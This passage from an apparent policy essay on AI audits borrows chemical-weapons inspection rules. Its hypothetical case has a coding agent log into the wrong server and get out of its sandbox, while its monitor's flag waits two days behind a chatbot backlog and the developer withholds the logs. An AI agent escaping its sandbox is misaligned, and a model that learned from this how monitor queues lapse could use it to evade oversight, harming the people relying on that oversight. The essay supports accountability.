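A treaty that let governments inspect one another's AI developers could reuse much of this, including the 12-hour vote. It would also need to cover computers abroad, because a company in one country can run its models in another. The chemical convention sets a useful precedent by covering places under a state's "jurisdiction or control" as well as its own territory. But a developer could copy a model to another data centre and delete the original during a four-day negotiation, which is too short a time for a government to move a chemical factory. Inspectors would therefore need the right to follow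 the model or its records beyond the original building to wherever they had gone.

### Reasons, referees and disclaimers

A contract could also use simpler measures, with or without a clock. Charnock and colleagues would already require the developer to justify a refusal. It would help if the developer had to give a written reason for each item it refused, stating which part of the item the reason covers and what it offers instead. The developer could not then withhold a whole database on security grounds if the concern applied to only one column. There would also be a written record if the developer later changed its explanation.

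Written reasons do little to constrain a developer that is willing to give bad ones, so the auditor needs someone to appeal to. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to the government if that fails. A company's oversight body can order staff to hand something over, but it isn't neutral, because its members oversee the company that a bad finding would hurt.

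Both sides would choose a neutral referee before the audit began. The referee would read the disputed material and decide whether it bears on the concern and whether the developer's reason for withholding it is true, which the auditor can't check alone. The referee would need enough technical knowledge to judge, no financial interest in the developer or its competitors, and time to rule within a day or two. Few people meet these conditions, and many who do probably already work for evaluators or developers.

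The contract would also have to specify what happens if the referee is late. The chemical weapons negotiators avoided this problem by giving the referee no role in perimeter disputes. If the two sides do not agree in time, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final. This does limited harm because that perimeter must contain the challenger's. A default in the developer's favour would be much more dangerous if the developer could choose a smaller area than the auditor requested.

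If all of this fails, the auditor can still report that she didn't get the evidence, which is known as a scope limitation. If the missing evidence concerns one part of the subject, she could give a qualified conclusion, which covers everything except that part. If she can't reach any conclusion on a subject, she could issue a disclaimer, which says so and explains why.

A disclaimer is useful only if the developer can't remove it. An agreement that lets a developer redact confidential information should therefore not let it redact the fact that it refused a request. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already lets Transluce publish such refusals.

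### The developer refuses the monitor's logs

Suppose the developer of the coding agent hires an auditor to investigate the customer's complaint. Three days after the agent logged in to the wrong server, she asks for the shared monitor's logs. She wants the entries for both the agent and the support chatbot, from the login until someone replied to the customer two days later, and any flags already waiting at the login. The developer refuses, saying that the logs contain customers' private conversations with the chatbot and reveal detection rules that an attacker could use.

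The auditor does not yet know any of this, but the logs would show that the monitor flagged the login within a minute. By then 1,000 other flags were already waiting, 960 of them from the chatbot, and the review team reviews 500 a day. So the agent's flag waited two days, although the developer had promised a review within an hour.

Under a deadline like the one for chemical weapons inspections, the developer would have 108 hours from the auditor's request to let her in, but it must first stop its software from deleting anything. The software normally deletes entries after a week, and the 108 hours would end seven and a half days after the login. Without the freeze, the entry she most needs would be deleted half a day before the developer had to let her in.

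The developer would like to offer only the agent's entries. The auditor would then see only 40 waiting flags, less than two hours' work for the review team, and the delay would look like carelessness by one reviewer. The rules don't allow this offer, because an alternative has to contain everything the auditor asked for. The developer could instead offer the monitor's logs for the whole month. That would give the auditor far more to search, but she would still be entitled to the entries she had named.

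The developer then uses managed access, hiding the conversations and the detection rules but leaving four fields for each flag: which product it came from, when the monitor raised it, when a person opened it, and what that person decided. The auditor can reconstruct the queue from these fields alone. To check that nobody has altered them, she picks 50 of the 1,000 waiting flags at random and compares their fields with the full entries on a company computer, with customers' names removed. If the developer had falsified 5% of the entries, she would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one of them, but only about a 40% chance if it had falsified 1%.

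The auditor reports that the monitor worked, that the review took two days, and that flags from another product caused the delay. She also reports what the developer hid and that this did not change her conclusion. The public learns what went wrong and that more reviewers or a separate queue would fix it.

If one of the 50 entries showed the chatbot giving a customer somebody else's medical details, the chemical rule on unrelated information would prevent the auditor from recording it unless the developer asked her to. That is too strict for an AI audit. It would be better to let her tell the developer and require a repair, and to specify in the contract whether the fault goes in the public report.

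**Under written reasons,** the developer must put its objection in a letter. The auditor replies by asking for the same entries without the conversations or the detection rules. The original objection no longer applies, so the developer must hand over the four fields or give another reason. Greengarden recommends that inspectors prepare several perimeters in advance to save time, and the auditor could likewise have prepared the smaller request.

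Suppose the company replies that its reviewing times are commercially sensitive, and the auditor publishes the exchange. The public now knows that the company records how long flags wait and doesn't want to show the figures, even though it has published a promise about them. Many readers will suspect that reviews are slow. They won't know about the chatbot, or whether the two-day delay was unusual. This version also has no deadline, so if the letters take more than four days and nobody has frozen the logs, the entry about the login will disappear.

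A referee could help the auditor at this stage. She would probably find that reviewing times are central to the complaint and that the developer's promise had made them a matter of public interest. The auditor would then get the same four fields as under the clock, and the public would learn the same facts and also the reason for the ruling.

**Under a disclaimer,** the developer doesn't have to explain itself. The auditor uses the sandbox's logs to establish that the agent got out. She writes that she can't determine whether the monitor flagged the login or how long a flag waited, because the developer withheld the monitor's logs. Her report as a whole is qualified, and she reaches no conclusion on whether the promise of a one-hour review was kept.

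| Device | What the auditor sees | What the public learns | If the developer ignores the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-style clock | Four fields for every flag, and a sample of full entries | The monitor worked, but a backlog from the chatbot delayed the review by two days | The developer breaks its contract, and the auditor can report this |
| Written reasons | Nothing, unless the developer runs out of reasons | What the developer refused and how it justified the refusal | The auditor can report that it gave no reason |
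| Referee | Whatever the referee orders, probably the four fields | The same as under the clock, plus the ruling | The auditor can report that it defied the ruling |
| Disclaimer | Nothing from the monitor | The one-hour promise is unverified because the developer withheld the logs | The disclaimer still works |

In the last column, every device depends on the auditor's right to say what happened. The disclaimer produces the least information but needs no cooperation, as long as the developer can't block publication. It is therefore needed alongside the other devices, though it is a poor substitute for them.

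A developer with damaging logs may prefer a disclaimer to an accurate report. It gains more from refusing to hand over the logs if innocent developers often refuse too, because readers then infer less from a refusal. Suppose that 30% of developers are hiding slow reviews, and that 80% of those would refuse. If 20% of the others would also refuse, to protect their customers' conversations, then a refusal raises the chance of slow reviews from 30% to about 63%. That is suspicious, but the company could still plausibly say it was only protecting its customers.

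Now suppose the auditor always offers to take the four fields without the conversations. Innocent developers have much less reason to refuse, so perhaps only 5% of them do. If guilty developers refuse as often as before, the chance of slow reviews after a refusal rises to about 87%. The numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact values. Readers can infer more from a disclaimer when the auditor has first offered a way to protect the developer's secrets, so her report should describe the offer the developer turned down.
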